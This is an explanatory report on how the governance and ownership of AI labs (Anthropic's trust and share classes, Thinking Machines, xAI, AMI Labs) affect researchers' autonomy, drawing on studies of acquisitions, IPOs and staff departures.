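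### How Anthropic limited its investors before going public

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It had raised about $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned only about 2% of the company that August, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (The Information) reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes.

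Anthropic instead sold non-voting shares to its biggest partners and gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a growing say over the board. Anthropic describes the trust as five people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove some of the directors. The number of those directors was to rise as the company passed certain dates and funding totals. The trustees choose their own successors. They own no shares in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) noted when former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined them, so they do not gain financially from a higher share price.

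On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, in a statement quoted by Kingston, a business ethics professor. The majority lasted about a month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three of its appointees alongside Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie.

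The trust could have restored this majority at any time by filling the seat, and the founders had not taken it away. But for at least four months, the trustees had formal authority over the board without enough directors to use it.

Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gave the trust's directors a chance to object to the most serious decisions about finished models, but it would not help a researcher who had lost access to the chips needed for an experiment.

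Because the trust agreement was private, outsiders could not tell how the trust could be changed. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. loops found no such power in Anthropic's charter, which allowed Class T shares to be converted only with the trust's consent, and concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque on October 22. Four days later, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator. The 33 exhibits include the trust and founder agreements, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

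### Who votes at Anthropic now

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The company now has five classes of stock. The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (November 17, 2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

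| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
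| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

Classes F, T and E carry no right to the company's profits. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly 10% of the company, based on a separate block of 846.8 million shares that makes up about 5%. They have slightly more than half of the general vote, and would keep that majority if they gave away most of their shares, as each has pledged to do.

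The founders control the Class F share's votes only if most of them agree on how to cast them. Otherwise, the votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. Dario Amodei therefore needs at least three other founders on his side. Because a deadlock would leave the decision to public shareholders, the founders have a good reason to settle disagreements first. Rijo reported that two charities have also irrevocably given Amodei the right to vote their shares.

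The trust still elects most of the board, and boards normally appoint and dismiss the chief executive. On paper, the directors it elects could therefore remove Amodei, as OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. His reading fits Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which reported that the employee stock would break ties on some corporate issues.

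If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff have an unusual formal right to vote in some conflicts between the founders and the trustees who are supposed to restrain them. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and had to threaten to resign. But Anthropic's employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so a researcher who quits in protest to work for a rival has no further say. They also vote as a group on corporate questions, which doesn't help an individual scientist whose project the company has rejected.

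### What Amazon and Google can still influence

Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares, which become ordinary voting shares only if someone unaffiliated buys them. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, according to Rijo. Neither company can use its shares to replace a director or order a change in research.

Anthropic's funding comes with other conditions. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted from the published contract. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of cash for chip rent. Even if Anthropic's founders overruled every public shareholder to keep an unprofitable research project, they might still cancel it to reach a revenue target or repay debt.

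The founders have also made promises to investors about research. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Researchers in that area can expect support, but someone with a very different idea would have to persuade executives who have told investors what they intend to build.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members in October as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A researcher worried about a dangerous model could try to reach them, but they would not be the natural people to ask about a rejected training method or a delayed paper.

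### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati has more personal control over Thinking Machines Lab than Amodei has over Anthropic. She founded Thinking Machines in February 2025, after leaving OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, led the company's $2 billion funding round that July at a $12 billion valuation.

Murati's board vote is reportedly weighted so that she always has a majority. With four other directors, it would have to count as at least five votes. Founding shareholders also reportedly have 100 votes for each vote of an ordinary shareholder, so founders with 1% of the shares could outvote everyone else by 100 to 99.

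These rules protected Murati from her investors but did not stop co-founders from leaving. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, eight months after the company's launch, and has since left Meta. Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. According to Fried, Metz moved to Meta that August and reported to Alexandr Wang.

Accounts of Zoph's exit conflict. Murati announced on January 14 that Thinking Machines had parted ways with him. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, announced his return the same day and said it had been in the works for weeks. People close to Thinking Machines told reporters Murati had dismissed him over his conduct, while Simo told her staff that OpenAI did not share those concerns. Both companies had reasons to prefer their own version. A start-up looks stronger if it dismissed an executive than if a rival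 hired him away, and OpenAI wanted its new employee to arrive in good standing.

Both accounts could be partly true, since Zoph may have been planning to leave when Murati dismissed him. Either way, he had no means of winning an argument with her inside the company. She had the authority to fire him, though he was the most senior technical person there, and his main bargaining tool, as a researcher whom rivals wanted, was to leave.

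Murati kept her position after the departures. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, stayed as chief scientist. In March the chipmaker Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum and agreed to a deal for a gigawatt of computing capacity. In July Murati's company released Inkling, a model whose weights anyone can download. The release shows that researchers there could make some important work public, but it was also part of the company's strategy, and Murati could presumably have kept the model closed.

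### xAI under Elon Musk

Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders, many of them researchers from other leading labs. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation with a stated public purpose, but gave up that status by May 2024. A founder with enough votes can remove a public purpose, so it restrains him very little.

Elon Musk also had enough control to merge his companies. In March 2025 xAI combined with his social network, X. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. SpaceX went public that June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News. Musk still ran the company, but researchers who had joined an AI start-up were now part of a business that also launched satellites.

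Four of xAI's co-founders left before SpaceX bought the company. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024 and Christian Szegedy left in early 2025. Igor Babuschkin left that August to start an investment firm, and Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of illness. After the purchase, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their exits within about a day of each other in February, and the remaining five had reportedly left by the end of March.

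Musk brought in managers from outside the founding group. Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley banker, became chief financial officer in October 2025. After the merger, Musk reportedly sent managers from SpaceX and Tesla to assess the work of xAI's staff. He said in February that a reorganization had meant parting with some people, and in March that xAI had not been built right the first time and was being rebuilt.

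Musk ran several companies and could not examine each proposal at xAI himself, so by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, its researchers should have had a lot of real authority. But a founder who owns several companies can borrow experienced managers from one to supervise another, so Musk could have other people examine the proposals for him.

The timing suggests that the merger and reorganization contributed to the later exits, but it does not show that all seven people left because they lost freedom. Some may have lost their jobs. Others may have thought xAI was falling behind, or felt free to leave once they could exchange their xAI shares for shares in SpaceX, which was about to go public. Musk controlled the lab both before and after they left, so investors did not take it away from its research founders.

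### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta after a long disagreement with its direction, and AMI Labs lets him pursue the research he had wanted to do at Meta. He is executive chairman, while Alex LeBrun runs the company as chief executive. The scientific leaders include Saining Xie, the chief science officer; Pascale Fung, who is responsible for research and innovation; and Mike Rabbat, who leads work on world models.

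In March 2026 AMI announced that it had raised $1.03 billion. Five investors led the round, including Jeff Bezos's investment company, Bezos Expeditions, and Nvidia also took part. The reported valuation was $3.5 billion. Investors bought about 23% of the company if that figure excludes the new money, or about 29% if it includes it. Either share would normally be too small to outvote the existing owners, but investors often negotiate board seats or vetoes too. AMI has not published who elects its directors, what investors can block or whether LeCun's shares carry extra votes.

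An executive chairman usually leads the board and helps run the company, so LeCun may still control the research even though he handed the daily work to LeBrun. However, other directors may be able to outvote him.

AMI's investors may gain influence later even if they have little now. The company does not expect to sell a product for about five years. Over that time, its $1.03 billion comes to about $206 million a year, which is less than Meta planned to spend on capital projects each day in 2026. AMI will probably need more money before it has much revenue, and new investors could then ask for rights that the first ones did not get.

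AMI probably offers scientists who share LeCun's interest in world models more freedom than Meta did, since they do not have to justify their work to a group building language models. But LeCun raised money for the company to test one scientific idea, so a researcher there who came to think that language models were the better approach would be in much the same position as LeCun was at Meta.

### When a researcher and the founder disagree

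| Lab | Who would decide | What could restrain the founder | Research founders who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, under a board mostly chosen by the trust | The trust, the other co-founders and, on some matters, employees | None of the seven |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati | A legal duty to weigh its public purpose; no known way to outvote her on the board | Tulloch, Zoph and Metz, among others |
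| xAI | Musk | General company law, but no separate body with power over the lab | All 11 |
| AMI Labs | LeBrun or LeCun, depending on the question | Not public | None known |

Of the four labs, only Anthropic has a published rule that lets people other than investors overrule the controlling founder, but that rule was written for decisions about the company. If Amodei and a senior scientist disagreed about which model to train, the trust's directors could intervene only by overruling or replacing the chief executive, and few boards would do that over a research plan.

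Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop are also public benefit corporations, but the law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public purpose. In a listed Delaware company, owning $2 million in shares is enough to sue. Some senior researchers at Anthropic could easily own that much, but a judge would consider whether the directors had weighed the company's purpose, not whether a particular experiment should have received more chips.

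The table covers only four labs, far too few to establish that researchers stay where more people can restrain the founder. The causes could also run the other way, since founders who already trust each other are more likely to agree to share control. Anthropic's co-founders also had a financial reason to stay even if they disagreed, because the company was growing rapidly and each held shares worth at least $16.8 billion at the price range in its November filing. Murati's co-founders, by contrast, had been at a new company for less than a year when rivals made their offers.

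Keeping investors out does not necessarily give researchers more freedom over their own projects. Aghion and Tirole's account implies that Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, is more likely to overrule researchers than an investor who knows little about training models. Investors are more dangerous to a whole line of work that earns nothing, because they don't need to understand the science to see that it is unprofitable. Founders with enough votes can protect that work if they believe in it.

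Departures can weaken founder control at Anthropic. Its seven founders lose their 50.1% of the vote if the number of them in the company that holds the Class F share stays below three for 90 days. At xAI, all 11 of Musk's co-founders left without weakening his control.

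## What studies of acquisitions, investors and star scientists find

Reporters covered the departures of LeCun, Lin and Shazeer because all three were famous, so their cases may not show what usually happens to researchers when a company gets a new owner or chief. Economists and management scholars have followed hundreds of thousands of lesser-known employees through takeovers and stock market listings. Few of those employees worked in AI, and the studies don't measure autonomy directly. Most count patents or job changes, which can rise and fall for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

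### Employees who arrive with their start-up

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census records to follow 230,000 people who joined a new employer through 3,700 acquisitions of high-tech start-ups between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared them with the same buyers' ordinary hires from the same year, matching the two groups by earnings, age and gender. In the first year after the takeover, 34% of the acquired employees left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap narrowed in later years. Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* gives 33% for the acquired group because it describes an earlier draft.

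Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their new employer, while most acquired employees have no say in the sale. To test this, Kim scored each company by how often its former employees had joined start-ups rather than established firms. Kim counted a move as a mismatch if the person's old company scored higher than the new one. Acquired employees were more likely to leave after a mismatch, while ordinary hires were hardly more likely to, presumably because they knew what the new company was like when they chose it.

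By this reasoning, companies should lose fewer people early on after license-and-hire deals, since Microsoft made individual job offers to Inflection's staff. But their choice was limited, because anyone who refused would have stayed at a start-up that was losing most of its people. The engineers whom Meta transferred in April 2026 had even less choice, although Meta had not been acquired.

The study's main weakness is that the records do not show whether people resigned or were dismissed. Kim left out people who spent less than two quarters with the buyer, and found that acquired employees who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left. This makes mass dismissals a less likely explanation but does not rule them out. The records also lack job titles, so the study cannot separate researchers from salespeople. The main sample excludes founders, so the results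 apply better to the staff who followed Suleyman or Luan than to the two men.

Some takeovers lose far more people than others. The published version of *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* found that the gap was smaller where the founders stayed together, where the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit, and among people who had worked at the start-up longer. Google met the first two conditions in its early years with DeepMind, when it left the lab in London under Hassabis. But buyers choose which start-ups to keep separate, and they may choose the ones that are already working well. Buying experience also seems to help. Among buyers that were a poor match for the start-up, turnover was 0.9 percentage points lower for each start-up they had bought before.

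In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, Kim also found that takeovers substantially increase the rate at which acquired employees start companies. Kim suggests they may leave to pursue ideas that the new owner gives low priority. Such a change in priorities is closer to a loss of research autonomy than turnover is, because it affects whose projects get support.

### Inventors after a takeover

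Patents name their inventors, so scholars can use them to track people between employers. Ernst and Vitt (2000), in *The influence of corporate acquisitions on the behaviour of key inventors*, studied 43 acquisitions and the few people who had produced many of each company's best patents. A substantial share of these key inventors left, or stayed and patented much less. However, people picked for an exceptional record tend to do less well afterward even if nothing else changes, so some of the decline might have happened without a takeover.

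A comparison group helps with this problem. Kapoor and Lim (2007) used two in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, a study of 54 acquisitions by US chip companies between 1991 and 1998. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Buying companies for new competencies*, acquired inventors produced less than inventors at similar independent companies for all five years after the deal. They also produced less than the buyer's own inventors for two years, but had caught up by the third.

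Reorganization disrupts people's work for a while, which explains the two-year gap with their new colleagues. The longer gap with independent companies suggests weaker incentives, because inventors at a large company have less control and a smaller share of the profits. The buyer may also have chosen companies that had already done their best work, and matching people by their past records cannot fully correct for that.

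Three recent studies have much larger samples. *The impact of biotech acquisitions on inventor productivity* (Verginer and Riccaboni, 2025) covers biotech acquisitions, *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi) covers drug companies, and *Monopolizing Minds* (He and Xue, 2025) covers mergers across US industries.

| Study | Sample | Comparison group | Departures | Output |
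|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verginer and Riccaboni | 15,318 inventors in 1,375 biotech acquisitions, 1990–2010 | Inventors at companies that other firms bought later | Up 13.5 percentage points | Patents weighted by citations down 35% |
| Ornaghi and Cassi | Inventors at drug companies that other firms bought, 1988–2015 | Inventors at drug companies without a takeover | Up 12 to 19 percentage points | Nearly one patent fewer for each inventor who stayed |
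| He and Xue | 21,500 inventors at purchased companies and 109,000 at buyers, about 3,000 mergers, 2005–2020 | Similar inventors whose employers did not merge | No change at purchased companies; 10% less likely at buyers after five years | Patents down 12–14% in both groups |

All three studies found that inventors produced fewer patents, but their results differ on whether more inventors left. This may be partly because the teams detected departures differently. Verginer and Riccaboni count an inventor as gone if no later patent for the merged company carries that person's name, so a scientist who became a manager or moved to a secret project would be counted as gone. Ornaghi and Cassi also reconstructed careers from patents, but checked some of them against LinkedIn. He and Xue used government employment records, which show where people worked, and found no increase in departures. The results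 may also differ because drug and biotech companies lose more people than companies in other industries.

Measuring AI researchers by their papers has the same problem. If a lab tightens its publication review, scientists who are still working there may seem to have left or stopped working.

He and Xue also examined mergers that companies announced and then abandoned. Inventors' patents and earnings did not fall significantly after the abandoned mergers, so a decline already under way is unlikely to explain the main result. He and Xue cite Seru (2014), who also found that inventors at purchased companies became less productive, and extend that finding to the buyer's own inventors.

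Their explanation is that a merger leaves inventors with fewer employers to bargain with. Suppose an innovation is worth M to a company. While two companies compete, an inventor who succeeds when the other company's inventor fails could take the idea to the rival for a fraction δ of its value. The inventor's own employer has to match that offer, and the inventor also gets a share β of whatever value is left. The inventor's pay is

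δM + β(M − δM).

A merger removes the rival, so the inventor's best outside offer falls to a smaller fraction, v, which replaces δ in the formula. If M is $10 million, δ is 0.8, v is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the inventor gets $8.4 million before the merger and $4.4 million after it. Expecting to earn about half as much from a success gives the inventor less reason to try for one. Consistent with this, patents and earnings fell most in technical fields where the merger removed an important competing employer.

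Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale in 2025 probably did little to weaken the bargaining power of Meta's researchers. Scale mainly labeled data, so few of them were likely to have gone to work there, and other labs were bidding hard to hire them. Microsoft's deal with Inflection, however, did remove a lab that trained large models. If several frontier labs merged, their researchers would lose much of the bargaining power that now helps them get chips and autonomy.

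### Which inventors stay

The evidence is mixed on whether the best people leave first after an acquisition. *Inventors' Response to Firm Acquisitions* (2007) covers 673 inventors at European companies targeted for acquisition in 2000 and 2001, and reports that the most productive and experienced stayed. Ornaghi and Cassi found that takeovers made top inventors more likely to leave, much as they did other inventors.

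How well a person's work fits the new owner's plans may matter more than talent. Verginer and Riccaboni measured this fit by counting the patent classes an inventor shared with the buyer. Inventors with four or more shared classes were least likely to leave and remained the most productive, while those with none were most likely to leave. Similarly, Ornaghi and Cassi found that output fell only slightly among people who stayed and worked with the buyer's existing staff, although the buyer may have picked the strongest newcomers for joint projects.

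The pattern fits what happened at FAIR, although Meta did not acquire the lab. LeCun's work on world models had little overlap with what his new colleagues were building. A FAIR scientist who already worked on language models would have had more to gain from Wang's arrival.

Buyers can also replace what they lose by hiring. *Hiring New Key Inventors to Improve Firms’ Post-M&A Inventive Output* (2020) found that companies that recruited new key inventors after a merger produced more inventions, and that their existing inventors improved too. This is only a correlation. A company with good prospects will find it easier to hire stars and would probably have invented more anyway.

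Hiring many stars at once may work less well. A 2011 study of Wall Street analysts in the journal *Organization Science* found that each additional star helped a team less than the one before, and that beyond a certain point more stars made the team worse. This might apply to Meta's new division, which has many prominent recruits. But analysts can each cover their own companies, while researchers building a model share one training run and one supply of chips. They have more to gain from cooperating and more to fight over, so the point at which more stars hurt the team could be quite different.

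### Researchers whose company goes public

Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, both went public in 2026. Comparing a company's patents before and after it goes public can mislead about how the listing affected its research, because companies often list just after a breakthrough, when their next results are likely to be less impressive anyway.

Bernstein (2011), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, addressed this problem by comparing companies that went public with companies that filed to do so in the same year and then withdrew. This comparison could still mislead, since a company might withdraw because its research was going badly. He therefore used the movement of the Nasdaq stock index in the two months after each filing. More companies withdraw when the index falls, and the fall is unlikely to be related to any one company's research.

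An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 90% of companies complete their listing when the index rises after they file, and 70% when it falls. Suppose also that the first group's later patents receive 8% fewer citations on average. The stock market changed the outcome for only 20% of companies, so the whole difference must come from them:

8% ÷ 0.20 = 40%.

The effect Bernstein reported happens to be the same size. Citations per patent fell by about 40% in the five years after a company went public, according to Andrews's (2013) summary of a later version of Bernstein's paper. That version covered nearly 2,000 companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003. In the 2011 draft, the decline was 50%. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave after a listing, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%.

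The number of patents did not change, according to the draft, but inventors at newly public companies worked on more conventional problems. This is the closest any of these studies comes to detecting a change in research direction, though citations cannot show whether managers ordered the change or inventors chose safer work themselves. Newly public companies also bought more technology from outside, and more than a fifth of their patents in the five years after listing came from companies they had acquired.

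Some executives seem able to protect research from shareholders. Quality fell less and fewer inventors left where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. By this logic, founder control should reduce the effect at Anthropic. However, companies do not combine the two jobs at random, and those that do may differ in other ways. Bernstein could not rule out a simpler explanation for part of the decline, that inventors had become rich and owned a smaller share of future successes.

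The method is also limited for studying AI labs because it measures the effect of going public only on companies whose listing depended on the state of the market. A company that investors are very eager to buy would go public in most conditions, so the estimate is little guide to how listing would affect it. Anthropic, with its record listing, may be such a company.

### What researchers give up to publish

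If researchers value freedom, some should accept less money to have it. This is hard to see in ordinary salary data because the most talented scientists get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, solved this problem by collecting several job offers made to each postdoctoral biologist in the sample.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters. One biologist is offered $100,000 by a company that lets its scientists publish and $115,000 by a company that does not, and she takes the $100,000 job. Another is offered $70,000 with publication and $80,000 without, and takes the $80,000 job. Someone who saw only the jobs they accepted would conclude that jobs allowing publication pay $20,000 more. Comparing each biologist's own offers shows that those jobs paid less, by $15,000 for the first biologist and $10,000 for the second.

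If the offers are otherwise alike, these choices imply that publishing is worth at least $15,000 a year to the first biologist and at most $10,000 to the second. If the first company later bans publication without raising her salary, she loses the equivalent of at least 15% of her pay, even though her contract, manager and title stay the same.

Stern found that real job offers with more scientific freedom paid less, including among jobs outside universities. The result appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person. The main weakness is the narrow sample, because biologists who have just finished a postdoc may care more about publishing than established scientists or engineers do.

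Tighter publication rules at Google DeepMind and Meta therefore hurt some researchers much more than others. Those who had turned down better-paid jobs in order to publish lost some of the freedom they had accepted in place of higher pay. They would have the strongest reason to leave, while colleagues who never cared about papers might hardly notice the change.

### Company money in AI research

Companies can also influence researchers they do not employ. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using the acknowledgments to identify funders. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of those with none.

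Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another and to cite more recent work. This could be because companies steer scientists toward the same few topics, or because they fund groups already working on popular ones. Comparing types of funding cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Acknowledgments are also a poor measure of research inside company labs, because scientists on a company salary often have no grant to acknowledge. The figures therefore probably reflect payments to universities better than the labs' own output. The data exclude NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and end in 2022, before Google DeepMind and Meta tightened their publication rules.

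### What carries over to AI labs

Employees of AI start-ups that larger companies absorb probably also leave at high rates early on, but the timing may differ. In Kim's data, the best-paid acquired employees were more likely than others to leave, but only from the second year, perhaps because they were waiting to receive their shares. AI employees could stay longer because their large share packages often vest over several years, or leave sooner because rivals make very large offers. Luan and Shazeer left after 20 and 22 months, but they were founders, whom Kim's main sample excludes.

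The drop in output is less certain to carry over to AI labs, because computing power matters so much in AI. An inventor whose chip company was taken over in the 1990s lost some control and a share of the profits, and gained little in return. For researchers who moved from Inflection to Microsoft, better access to chips could easily outweigh a year of disruption.

Any disruption does more harm when project cycles are short. The inventors in Kapoor and Lim's study needed two years to catch up with their new colleagues, which would cover several generations of AI models. AI teams may also settle in faster than those inventors did, since Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model a little over nine months after Zuckerberg created the lab. But the group that built that model had many new recruits and priority access to resources, so its speed is weak evidence of how long the older teams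 needed to recover.

Stern's finding probably applies to AI researchers who care about publishing, but the size of the pay gap does not. At salaries in the millions, even a small percentage is a large sum, and people who have already earned enough may be willing to give up much more.

Most of this research follows people whose company got a new owner. At FAIR and Qwen, the owner stayed the same, but executives changed the researchers' leaders or the structure around them. He and Xue's results for inventors at acquiring companies are the closest to FAIR's situation, but He and Xue attribute the decline they found to a shortage of competing employers, which AI researchers did not face in 2025.

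## How much a researcher's departure proves

A researcher's departure is evidence of lost autonomy only to the extent that departures are more common where autonomy has fallen. Reporters and colleagues often infer such a loss when a respected researcher leaves soon after a reorganization. The suspicion is reasonable, since people who can no longer do the work they want have a good reason to go. But researchers also leave labs that have given them nearly everything they asked for, as Shazeer seems to have done.

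### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organization can actively respond by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining to try to change things, which he called voice. Leaving often means giving up colleagues, projects and shares, so people seldom do it for no reason. But outsiders can learn very little about the reason from a resignation alone. LeCun and some former FAIR employees, for example, drew opposite conclusions from the exits of early 2025.

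A complaint is more informative than a departure alone because it names a problem, such as the shortage of chips that Leike described or the Pentagon contract that Turner opposed. Managers pay more attention to complaints from people who could easily leave. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) summarized a Financial Times report that Shengjia Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed the paperwork. Meta then gave him the title of chief AI scientist, according to four people. A Meta spokesman said Zhao had held a leadership role from the start, which doesn't contradict the report. If the report is right, Zhao gained status by threatening to leave, but a count of departures would not include him. It would also omit a junior colleague who lost autonomy but stayed without a rival offer.

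The silence of people who stay proves little. Complaining takes time, can bring reprisals and often works only when many people do it together, so each may wait for someone else to start. Loyalty keeps some unhappy people from leaving. If the most outspoken people go first, a lab may get quieter as conditions get worse. Some people also complain without leaving, so looking only at resignations misses their objections. According to Nolan, Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the restrictions in the Pentagon contract "meaningless weasel words".

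### One exit and one new rule

A single departure is only weak evidence that a lab's researchers have lost autonomy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 labs reorganize, and researchers lose autonomy at half of them. One senior researcher is followed at each lab, and that person leaves within a year at 40 of the 100 labs where autonomy fell and at 25 of the 100 where it did not. Researchers therefore lost autonomy at 40 of the 65 labs with a departure, or about 62%. Learning that the senior researcher left should raise the estimated chance that autonomy fell only from 50% to about 62%.

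Suppose also that someone documents a new restriction, such as an extra approval for papers, in 30 of the labs where autonomy fell and in 5 of the others. In those 5, either nobody enforces the rule or the report is mistaken. Of the 35 labs, 30 lost autonomy, or about 86%. Documented restrictions are less common than departures, but they are stronger evidence of lost autonomy because they are rare in labs where researchers are as free as before.

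| What an outsider learns | Chance if autonomy fell | Chance if it did not | Probability that autonomy fell, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher leaves | 40% | 25% | 62% |
| The researcher stays | 60% | 75% | 44% |
| Someone documents a new restriction | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Nobody documents one | 70% | 95% | 42% |

The general rule is

odds after the news = odds before × (chance of the news if autonomy fell ÷ chance if it did not).

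The exit multiplies the odds by 1.6, and the restriction multiplies them by 6. If a lab had both, and neither made the other more likely, the odds would be 9.6 to 1. That is a probability of about 91%, only five percentage points higher than with the restriction alone.

People can reasonably disagree about these numbers. Someone who thinks contented senior researchers almost never leave might put their chance of leaving at 5% instead of 25%, and the same departure would then raise the probability to 89%. Much of the disagreement about what a departure means comes from different estimates of how often contented researchers leave.

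The example also overstates how much a departure usually proves, because it follows one researcher chosen in advance, while reporters write about whoever leaves. Suppose a lab has 20 well-known researchers, each with a 10% chance of leaving in an ordinary year and a 20% chance in a year when autonomy falls. If they decide separately, at least one leaves in 88% of ordinary years and 99% of years when autonomy falls. If the probability that autonomy had fallen was 50% beforehand, news that "a famous researcher has left" raises it to only 53%.

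### Ten people who leave together

If each of ten exits multiplied the odds of reduced autonomy by 1.6, together they would multiply them by about 110, and the probability that autonomy fell would exceed 99%. That calculation assumes the ten people decided independently, which researchers seldom do. Dean and three colleagues left Google for the same new company, and two AlphaFold veterans followed Jumper to Anthropic. Tom Hurd, founder of the British data company Zeki Data, said that more DeepMind researchers than usual were starting companies and "bringing some of their friends with them" (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

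Suppose nine people would follow their team leader whatever her reason for leaving. Their exits then add no evidence beyond hers, and the probability that autonomy fell stays at 62%. More realistically, unhappy colleagues are somewhat more likely to follow. If a leader and nine colleagues leave together in 8% of the labs where autonomy fell and 4% of the others, the group exit raises the probability to 67%.

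Researchers who have never worked together can still leave for the same reason, such as a delayed model or a rival's recruiting campaign. Ten departures are closer to ten independent pieces of evidence when the people worked on different teams, went to different places and gave their own specific reasons. They are still not fully independent, because all ten people had the same employer in the same year.

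### How many people leave anyway

Most news stories about a departure omit the base rate, the share of people who would have left even without a reorganization. Two companies have published figures that help estimate it.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks the careers of more than 650 million people, published retention rates on May 20, 2025. Fortune (2025) described the rates as covering employees hired over the previous two years, which would mix people who had stayed for 20 months with new arrivals. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* defines them more usefully as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later.

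Zeki's newer, narrower data come from public information compiled in August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. The data exclude managers and executives, so they would miss some of the famous departures, and they may undercount the people in the jobs they cover. The yearly losses in the table assume that the same share of SignalFire's group left in each of the two years.

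| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied loss per year | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire published its figures about three weeks before Meta announced the Scale deal. At Meta's rate, about ten of 50 recent hires would have left in a year even if Wang had not joined. The rate is only a rough guide to FAIR, because it covers other staff as well as researchers, and newer employees tend to leave sooner than established ones. It probably also includes layoffs.

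DeepMind comes second in one column and last in the other, partly because the two companies measured different things. Zeki's ratio of hires to departures can fall when a lab hires fewer people, even if nobody becomes more likely to leave. A lab that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of 12 to 1 if it hires 1,200 and 2 to 1 if it hires 200. DeepMind's ratio fell by that much between the second quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. Hurd noted that the fall coincided with stricter publication rules, but it also coincided with very rapid hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI.

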